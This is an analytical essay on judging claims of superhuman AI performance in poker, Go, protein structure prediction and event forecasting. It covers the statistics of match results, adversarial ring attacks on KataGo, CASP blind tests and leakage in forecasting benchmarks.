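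In the same announcement, Carnegie Mellon and the casino that hosted the match called the result a "statistical tie". This treats a result that misses the 95% threshold as a draw, as Microsoft's definition of translation parity does. The best estimate still put the humans well ahead, and Ganzfried called the result a "relatively decisive win for the humans".

### Libratus

Two of Claudico's opponents, Dong Kim and Jason Les, returned in January 2017 with two other specialists to play its successor, Libratus. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) report that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 20 days and beat each of the four. The prize pool was $200,000, and $120,000 of it depended on how well each professional did. The result's p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, so a rough 95% interval for the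 advantage runs from 7 to 23. This is much stronger evidence than Deep Blue's score.

The p-value assumes that the hands were independent and that conditions stayed the same, which was not quite true. Each night Libratus computed responses to some of the bet sizes that the humans had used most, and the developers added the finished ones to its strategy. A gap that the professionals found one day could be gone the next. People had the same concern about Deep Blue, although Libratus's repairs were automatic and its developers described them openly. The match is good evidence that Libratus with nightly repairs was better than those four players, but weaker evidence about any fixed version of the program.

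### How AIVAT removes luck

Pluribus played only 10,000 hands of six-player poker, where duplicate deals are harder to arrange. Brown and Sandholm could reach a conclusion from so few hands because they used AIVAT, a statistical method that Burch and colleagues had developed.

AIVAT starts with a function that estimates how much a position is worth to the program. At each random event whose probabilities are known, such as the dealing of a card, it calculates the average estimate over everything that could have happened, and subtracts the estimate for what did happen. It then adds the difference to the chips won:

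$$\text{corrected result} = \text{chips won} + \sum_{\text{events}} \big(\mathbb{E}[u] - u(\text{what happened})\big)$$

For example, suppose AIVAT estimates that one card in four would make the program's position worth 10 chips and that any other card would make it worth −2, for an average of 1. If a good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 9 chips from the program's result, and if a bad card comes, it adds 3. These corrections average zero (¼ × −9 + ¾ × 3 = 0), so they don't favour either side in the long run. Corrections based on poor estimates also average zero, but they remove less of the luck.

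The method can treat the program's own decisions in the same way, because a poker program chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. The method also averages over all the private cards the program might have held in the same situation. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

In tests by Burch and colleagues, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4. By the square-root rule, a match then needs about a tenth as many hands, so the 65,000 hands in the earlier example become about 6,300.

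### Pluribus and its dependence on the correction

Pluribus played against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won at least $1 million at poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, after a correction for luck called AIVAT. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the uncorrected result, in actual chips, as a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. The uncorrected result is too imprecise to contradict the corrected one, but the claim that Pluribus beat this group depends entirely on AIVAT.

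The result also depends on using a one-sided test for whether Pluribus was better. A two-sided test, which also covers the possibility that it was worse, would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a few hands can shift the average. The humans played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the lead from 4.8 to 5.1. Brown and Sandholm were right to leave them out, because researchers who can choose when to stop can stop at a favourable moment.

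AIVAT creates a similar opportunity. Kim and Sandholm took the published Pluribus hands and adjusted the value function after seeing the results. For each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, they could make the player appear to have won with one set of adjustments and lost with another, each time with a minuscule p-value. The corrections are guaranteed to average zero only if researchers choose the function before they see the data. Kim and Sandholm say that the original analysis was correct, though Sandholm co-wrote it. Outsiders cannot fully repeat it because they don't have the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm corrected only for the cards and got −2.2 with a standard error of 7.5, which is too imprecise to show whether Pluribus was better or worse than its opponents.

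In the second Pluribus experiment, one professional played against five copies of the program. Darren Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5, but only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best player of six-player no-limit cash games, later played 5,000 hands in the same format and lost only about 0.5 per 100, too little to distinguish from breaking even. Pluribus was probably better than the professionals as a group, but the evidence that it was better than the best of them is weak.

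### What a match leaves open

A match measures strength against particular opponents under particular rules. In the Claudico and Pluribus matches, every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so the results do not cover tournaments, where some players have far more chips than others. The results also do not show who would make the most money against ordinary players. Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because that would have made it exploitable too. A professional who is good at finding weak players' habits might well win more money from those players than Libratus would, even if the professional lost to Libratus.

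An average can also hide a weakness that opponents have not found yet. Claudico had prepared for only certain bet sizes and treated any other bet as a nearby one. Ganzfried describes a hand in which this made it misjudge how much money was at stake. It folded after betting more than half its chips, even though it had a 33% chance of winning and needed only about 25% to justify calling. Brown and Sandholm measured how much such rounding could lose in a small version of poker, where a computer can calculate the best counter-strategy. Against that strategy, the rounding method lost 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while the method used in Libratus lost 11.9. No human would play the perfect counter-strategy, but someone with enough time to study a program might find part of it.

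Ten or twenty days may not be enough time for people to find a program's weaknesses. Programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them after playing them more. Few people have had that chance with Pluribus, whose developers withheld the code because people play poker for money. Anyone can download a chess engine and play it as often as they like, yet since Kramnik's defeat no grandmaster has found a way to beat one reliably on equal terms. That record is better evidence that chess engines are superhuman than any six-game match could be.

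## Go: what adversarial testing added to match results

Go programs had a record much like that of chess engines. They had beaten the best professionals, anyone could download a strong one, and for about three years nobody published a reliable way to beat that program. Then researchers trained a second program solely to find its weaknesses. The second program won almost every game against the first, and people could learn its strategy.

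### The match record

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expected the loss to help his team find weaknesses in the program. Five games are weak evidence, since a player only as strong as Lee would win at least four of them 19% of the time. But AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017, and another program, ELF OpenGo, later won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the top 30. The 95% confidence interval for ELF OpenGo's win rate against such players starts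 at 83%.

KataGo, released in 2019, is a free, open-source program of the same kind. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then follows promising sequences. Search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that KataGo played like a weak professional without search and was better than any human when using more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, the paper put it more than 600 Elo points above the top human. Like chess engines' ratings, these figures come from a chain of games between programs, which here began with ELF OpenGo's 20 wins. The attack described in the same paper showed how misleading such a chain can be.

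### How Wang and colleagues trained the attacker

Wang and colleagues attacked a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. They could feed any position into its network and see the output, but they did not use the network's internal values. The attacking program began with random play and trained only against KataGo, instead of against itself as Go programs normally do. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan moves that exploited KataGo's particular mistakes.

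Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo, because an attacker that loses every game learns very little. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

The first attacker Wang and colleagues trained relied on something close to a technicality. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while a few enemy stones still stood in its territory, which costs a player that territory under the rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the training. The new attacker won by capturing stones rather than through a technicality.

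### The cyclic attack

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the new attacker's wins move by move. The attacker played poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%. At move 20 the attacker began a small group that looked certain to die. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It didn't, and losing the ring decided the game. In games like this KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture.

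KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network has trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games. KataGo had by then played about 57 million training games against itself. Those games had not exposed the weakness because neither side was set up to find it, a different problem from that of Deep Blue's match, which had too few games.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to outplay professionals. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had made a mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

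The attacker is a bad Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points and then by 65.5. The attacker was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of more than 600 points, so a rating based only on those games would make it by far the strongest player in the world.

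### Other programs, and a human attacker

Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against the program Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. Playing under normal conditions, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the same server's top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

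### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three fixes for the weakness that the attack exposed. Each coped well with the original attacker but failed once the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. These results suggest that the problem was more than a single bug that a developer could fix.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
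|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Wu had introduced the simplest defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings in them. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But by the end of 2023 a retrained attacker was winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues had also found an attack that needed no ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. The next attacker built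 a larger, longer ring and beat that version too.

For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained against that final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The defence did help, since the attacker won less than half its games, but that is still a very high win rate for an opponent with such a weak strategy. The defended KataGo was also weaker than the original in games between the two, with the original winning 66% at 4,096 visits each.

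The last defence tested whether the type of network was to blame. The vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a ring attack still beat it. The researchers now suspect the training method, because a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent that benefits from building such a ring.

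Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between the rings barely matter to a human defender, while KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### Results from 2026

According to KataGo's website, the project began moving to transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and these are stronger than the older ones. Their greater strength does not show that the vulnerability has been fixed, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was still vulnerable, although they allowed that a much deeper one might do better. The site's ratings do not show it either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the new networks to find out.

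In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting every game two stones ahead. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out this handicap, the most important condition of the match. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in Hong Kong's 信報, reports that Shin began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and that the two sides mostly contested territory without a fierce fight in the middle.

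A handicap match in Go, like a chess match at knight odds, measures the size of a gap in strength that everyone accepts. The world's best player, playing ordinary Go, lost one game in three to KataGo despite a two-stone head start. Pelrine, using the ring attack, beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. No single number for KataGo's strength can account for both results.

### Is a beatable program superhuman?

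Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs: strong human players beat the strongest AIs*. There is a good case for that view. People usually decide who is better at Go by who wins under the normal rules, and Pelrine won almost every game that way. Nobody would call a human player the best in the world if a well-prepared amateur could beat them in 14 games out of 15.

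The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to novices, so beating KataGo is not enough to make a player better than KataGo. "Better" must therefore refer to results against a range of opponents. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues use the word this way. They call KataGo superhuman because of its average play and treat its worst-case play separately.

The difficulty with an average is that it depends on who the opponents are, and they can change. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against people who play normally but only one in 15 against people who know the attack. Suppose also that a human champion wins 90% against both groups. If a share *q* of opponents use the attack, KataGo's overall win rate is

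$$0.99\,(1-q) + 0.067\,q$$

This falls below the champion's 90% once *q* passes about 10%. The same frozen program could be superhuman in 2022, when hardly anyone knew the attack, but not in a later tournament where one player in eight had learned it. So KataGo was superhuman against opponents who played normally, and the claim should include that condition. "Superhuman at Go" alone suggests that people cannot beat the program, which is false of every version that Pelrine defeated.

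A defender of KataGo could object that no human champion has been tested this way. The attacker trained on about a million games against an opponent that never tired or learned. The same training against a fixed copy of Shin Jin-seo would probably find weaknesses too, but nobody can run that experiment, so we don't know how serious they would be.

There is still some indirect evidence, and I think it favours the humans.

 

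Professionals spend their careers studying one another's games for weaknesses, and no known strategy lets a novice beat a champion. A professional who once lost a large ring of stones would also learn to watch for rings of every shape, whereas KataGo kept losing to new variations after more than a year of training on examples. Freezing KataGo made the comparison unfair, but the defence study largely corrected this by training the program between attacks, and it still lost.

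Tseng and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require attacking a champion. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of the decisions and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails, since an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring practically every time. The test favors people, because an all-knowing observer picks the moment and the person never has to notice the danger unprompted. But it identifies the failures a human would have avoided, which are the ones that would matter most to someone replacing a human with a machine.

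### Which claims need a worst-case standard

Average results are enough to support the claim that KataGo finds better moves than professionals do in ordinary games, which is what most people who study with it need. The claim that no human can beat it concerns its worst case, so a single repeatable counterexample refutes that claim. Worst-case performance also matters for any system whose opponents choose its inputs and gain from its mistakes, such as a fraud detector or a spam filter. Wang and colleagues add automated trading and self-driving cars, where one rare failure can outweigh the benefits of many good decisions.

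Worst-case claims are also harder to support than to refute. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. Training their attackers took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version each one beat. These figures are only upper limits, because an undiscovered attack may need less. A failed search for attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the developer reports who searched, what access they had, how much computing power they used, and whether they could try again after each repair.

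## Protein structure prediction: blind tests against experiment

Predictions of protein structure can be checked against laboratory measurements, whereas a claim about a Go program depends on which opponents it plays. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but measuring it can take months or years. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to compute the shape from the protein's sequence, the order of amino acids in the chain.

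### How CASP works

Researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years since 1994 in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind prospective test. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet published. The organisers release only the sequences. Expert groups usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, while servers that make predictions without human help have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. Under the current rules (CASP, 2026), assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, and participants may not contact them directly.

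This timetable rules out the kind of contamination that undermined the reading tests, because training data cannot include an unpublished structure. It can include similar proteins, which is legitimate but makes a target easier to predict. CASP therefore sorted its targets by their resemblance to known structures, so readers could see how much a method depended on that resemblance. The test also relies on laboratories to keep the structures secret, since someone there may already know them.

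Developers can't choose a favourable test afterwards. Every group receives the same proteins, and CASP publishes all the predictions, so no group can hide its failures. The assessors may add new measures of accuracy, but they don't compete, and where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria, which shows how much a change in criteria affects the results.

The proteins are not a random sample, though. In the 2020 round, 42 of the 52 measured structures came from X-ray crystallography, which works only on proteins that form crystals. Many proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, and CASP results provide little evidence about those stretches.

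### GDT_TS and the 2020 result

The usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of these atoms within *d* ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If 70% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å, the score is (70 + 90 + 100 + 100)/4 = 90.

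A GDT_TS score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat scores above 90 as competitive with experiment because measured structures also contain errors and, in earlier rounds, the best predictions levelled off at about 90 even for the easiest proteins. This argument is indirect because it infers the accuracy of measurements from the scores of older prediction programs. A prediction can also reach 90 with 40% of the checked atoms more than 1 Å out of place, and GDT_TS does not measure the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and often carry out the protein's chemistry.

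In the 14th round, CASP14, DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold2. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, some of them parts of larger proteins. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives among known structures, the best predictions averaged roughly 85, up from a little over 60 two years earlier.

Another group scored higher than AlphaFold2 on only four of the 96 targets. This is a demanding comparison, because AlphaFold2 was in effect competing with the best of the other groups on each target. CASP14 had 97 groups from 19 countries, though not all of them took part in this category.

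AlphaFold2 competed against expert groups that used their own software, including some groups whose ideas DeepMind had built on. Nobody compared it with unaided people, which would have had little point because people don't work out protein structures in their heads. DeepMind also entered as an expert group rather than as a server. Strictly, the result shows that one team with its program beat the other teams with theirs. DeepMind's team was larger than a typical academic group and may have had more computing power. These advantages don't make the predictions less accurate, but they matter to a claim about what the program could do by itself.

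### Why measurement made a better answer key than agreement

If CASP had judged predictions by agreement among experts, it could have overlooked the most accurate models. During the pandemic, before the CASP14 results were known, participants modelled ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19, none of which had a measured structure. They used programs that estimate accuracy to pick the best model of each protein, but the programs disagreed widely. Laboratories later solved two of the ten structures. AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate, yet only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold's models were far from any consensus because they were so much better than the others.

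Measurements can be wrong as well. CASP14 included three structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and the best predictions for two of them scored very low. One of these proteins is flexible, so the prediction may show a shape it does take. For the other, the prediction fitted the raw NMR data better than the laboratory's own structure did. Crystals can also distort a protein by pressing its copies together. In seven targets, an assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best models disagreed with the measurement, and 64 of them were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal.

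The predictions also helped laboratories with their own work, which is a form of outcome evidence. Researchers used CASP14 models to solve three difficult crystal structures and to correct an error in another target's measured structure.

Because the experimental measurements can be wrong, it is hard to say how accurate AlphaFold2 is. A defender of the program can blame any disagreement on the measurement. Low scores were more common where the experimental data were poor, but the hardest proteins also tended to have the poorest data, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the difficulty of the proteins explained the low scores.

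### AlphaFold against the raw X-ray data

A published crystal structure is partly an interpretation. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal, compute a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured how well AlphaFold2's predictions fitted the maps themselves, using 102 good ones made without reference to the published models. AlphaFold predictions had helped to produce the maps, so any bias probably favoured the program. The structures dated from December 2021 to May 2022, after DeepMind had released AlphaFold2's code, so the program is unlikely to have trained on them.

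The predictions' correlation with the maps averaged 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Much of the problem was that predicted molecules were slightly bent, or had their parts at the wrong angle to each other. When Terwilliger and colleagues bent the predictions to correct this, the correlation rose to 0.67.

I would not put much weight on the gap between 0.56 and 0.86, because crystallographers had built the published models to fit the same X-ray data. A fairer comparison is with a repeat experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues found 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which laboratories had crystallised the same protein in two different ways, and measured how much the two structures in each pair differed.

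| | Prediction compared with measured structure | Two measured structures compared |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) difference between backbones | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Backbone atoms more than 2 Å apart | 10%, where AlphaFold2 was very confident | 5% |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

The first row covers all 215 structures in the original collection, and the side-chain figures for AlphaFold2 leave out its low-confidence predictions. By these measures, a prediction is a less accurate guide to a protein's structure than a second crystal. Errors were no rarer among the amino acids that biologists cared about most. The papers describing the 102 structures mentioned 733 amino acids by name, and AlphaFold2 got 7% of those side chains clearly wrong too.

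Part of the difference arises because AlphaFold2 received only the sequence, whereas both crystals in a pair contained the same additional molecules, which can change a protein's shape. This is a partial defense of the program, but it does not help a researcher who wants to skip the experiment.

The sample also favored AlphaFold2. The program gives each amino acid a confidence score, and 86% of those in the sample scored very high, compared with 36% in human proteins generally. In a larger test by DeepMind, the median error was 2.3 Å instead of 1.0 Å. The confidence scores are useful, but even the most confident predictions are sometimes badly wrong. The share of backbone atoms more than 2 Å out of place was 10% in the most confident predictions and 77% in the least confident.

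A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, can usually ignore errors of this size, but a chemist designing a drug to fit between particular side chains cannot. The claim that AlphaFold2 was better than other predictors in 2020 is about as well established as any in this field. The further claim that it matches experiment holds for the overall path of the backbone in most CASP targets but often fails in the details.

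### What the 2024 round found

John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Randolph points out in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that this description applies to a specific benchmark, not to all of structural biology. The 2024 round, CASP16, tested several problems outside that benchmark, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

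For single proteins, accuracy had hardly changed since 2022, even though DeepMind had since released AlphaFold3. This was probably because most predictions already agreed with the measurements about as closely as experimental error allows. Most of the remaining failures involved proteins of 500 amino acids or more. The most accurate entrant was an automatic server, Yang-Server, which did slightly better than AlphaFold3. For much of CASP's history, groups with human input had beaten the servers.

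By then most entrants, and nearly all the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold in their own methods. Yang-Server, for example, combined it with a more careful search for related sequences. A group that beats AlphaFold3 in CASP today has therefore usually shown only that experts using AlphaFold can outperform AlphaFold alone.

Experts could still improve on AlphaFold for complexes, in which several proteins bind together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the top groups significantly outperformed AlphaFold's default predictions. They refined the sequence data, sometimes modelled only part of a protein, and generated huge numbers of candidates before choosing among them. Two leading groups, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, had a clear advantage when assessors counted each group's best model for a target, but a smaller one when they counted only the first model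 each group submitted. The second measure is closer to real use, because a user without the measured structure can't tell which of several models is best.

Complexes of an antibody with its target were much harder to predict. AlphaFold2 relies partly on evolution to infer where two proteins touch, because a mutation on one side of a contact often goes with a matching mutation on the other. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* notes that antibodies and their targets lack this signal. An immune system makes new antibodies within a lifetime, so the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history. The most successful group in CASP16 combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method for fitting molecules together, and still did poorly on three of eight such complexes.

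The result was the opposite for small drug-like molecules. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, placed them in their target proteins more accurately than any participating group did. Its median error was just over 1 Å, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest is roughly the accuracy a chemist would need, so about half its predictions were good enough. The test was fairly easy, because laboratories had already published structures of the same proteins with similar molecules. Predictions of how tightly the molecules would bind were poor. Their rank correlation with the measurements was 0.42, which means they put two molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving participants the measured structures did not improve these predictions.

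### RNA and the claims made between rounds

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, is the clearest example of why the field needs blind tests. CASP16 tested predictions for 42 RNA targets. Where no similar structure was known, almost all the predictions were poor. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods on those targets, although some people had claimed, according to CASP's website, that it had solved the problem. The best group used both deep learning and traditional methods. In one molecule, the closest prediction got nearly all the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right but none of the six unusual ones.

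Laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so programs have less to learn from and tests are harder to interpret. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk about a separate blind test for RNA, Miao (2026) warns that data leakage is now a real risk and separates molecules that resemble known structures from those that don't.

In July 2026, *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026) reported that RNAbpFlow, a program from Virginia Tech, had predicted 12 of 14 RNA structures correctly in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold3. Fourteen targets are too few to establish the difference. In the case most favourable to RNAbpFlow, it succeeded on every target that AlphaFold3 did and on four more. If the programs were equally good, RNAbpFlow would still win all four of the targets on which they differed one time in 16. RNAbpFlow also remained weak on larger RNA molecules, and its developers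 planned to enter CASP that summer.

### First places in CASP17

CASP (2026) lists 195 expert groups and 74 servers as registered for the 2026 round, CASP17. The organisers focused the round on the tasks that deep learning had handled badly, including antibody complexes, RNA, and large or unusual proteins, so a lower average score than in 2020 would not mean that the programs had got worse.

CASP scheduled the assessments for release at the end of November, just before its conference in Rome. On 30 November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories. These included single proteins, protein complexes overall and immune complexes, the category that covers antibodies. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction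 engines in parallel and selects from the structures they produce, much as the best groups did for complexes in 2024.

The information came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team, and the report includes rankings but no accuracy scores. A team could rank first on immune complexes by predicting nearly all of them correctly, or by failing on slightly fewer than its rivals. The ranking supports the claim that this team predicted them better than its rivals did. Whether the predictions are good enough to replace an experiment depends on how close they are to the measured structures, which the ranking doesn't show.

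## Forecasting world events: questions with no answer yet

Forecasting future events is an even cleaner blind test than CASP. In CASP, someone in a laboratory may already know a protein's structure when the predictions come in, whereas nobody knows on Monday whether a central bank will cut interest rates on Friday. The forecast can be checked once the bank has decided.

By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with panels of top human forecasters, and probably ahead on questions about statistical series, such as whether an inflation rate will rise. Earlier claims that AI had passed the humans relied on tests that used past events, and most of this advantage disappeared.

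### One forecaster, a panel or a market

A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the term for roughly the top 2% of the volunteers in a tournament that US intelligence began funding in 2011.

As with other experts, the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters is usually harder to beat than one superforecaster's. A third point of comparison is the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a set amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. The price reflects the views of many people with money at stake and moves as news arrives, so seeing it helps a forecaster a lot.

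### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In this example, Ana and Ben answer the same four questions.

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
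|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.085 | | 0.205 |

Ana is closer than Ben on every question. But if Ben had answered only the first two, he would have averaged 0.04 and appeared twice as accurate as Ana. Brier scores are comparable only when both sides answer the same questions, or when someone corrects for difficulty. Both sides must also answer at the same time, since a forecaster who waits a week has another week of news to use.

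Many questions share a cause. A surprise recession would affect forecasts about unemployment, share prices and interest rates all at once. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have an average correlation of ρ from one question to another, *n* questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 17.

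### The Center for AI Safety's claim of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a set of instructions. The bot searched for news, weighed reasons for and against the event, and gave a probability.

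Phan and colleagues tested the bot, FiveThirtyNine, on 177 past events from the forecasting website Metaculus and let it read only articles published before a certain date. Its accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the crowd of Metaculus users. The researchers reasoned that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine".

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the crowd's combined forecast has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A bot that matched the crowd's accuracy would outperform nearly all individual users, but it would not necessarily beat the best of them or a panel made up only of superforecasters.

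The larger problem was leakage, where a system tested on past events receives information about their outcomes. In the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024), one critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of a test question, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Another critic noted that the order of search results can leak the outcome even if the articles are unedited, because once an attack has happened, search engines may rank articles that predicted it above those that dismissed it.

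Answers also leaked through the model's training data. Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023, too early for it to know the answers. But the researcher Danny Halawi found that it knew Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives late that month, and a Metaculus question in the data was about that event.

Halawi then ran the bot on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. That gap is about as large as the bot's lead over someone who always answers 50%. Some commenters wanted a second check of the rerun, which is reasonable, but the rerun suggests that the original result depended heavily on which questions were in the test.

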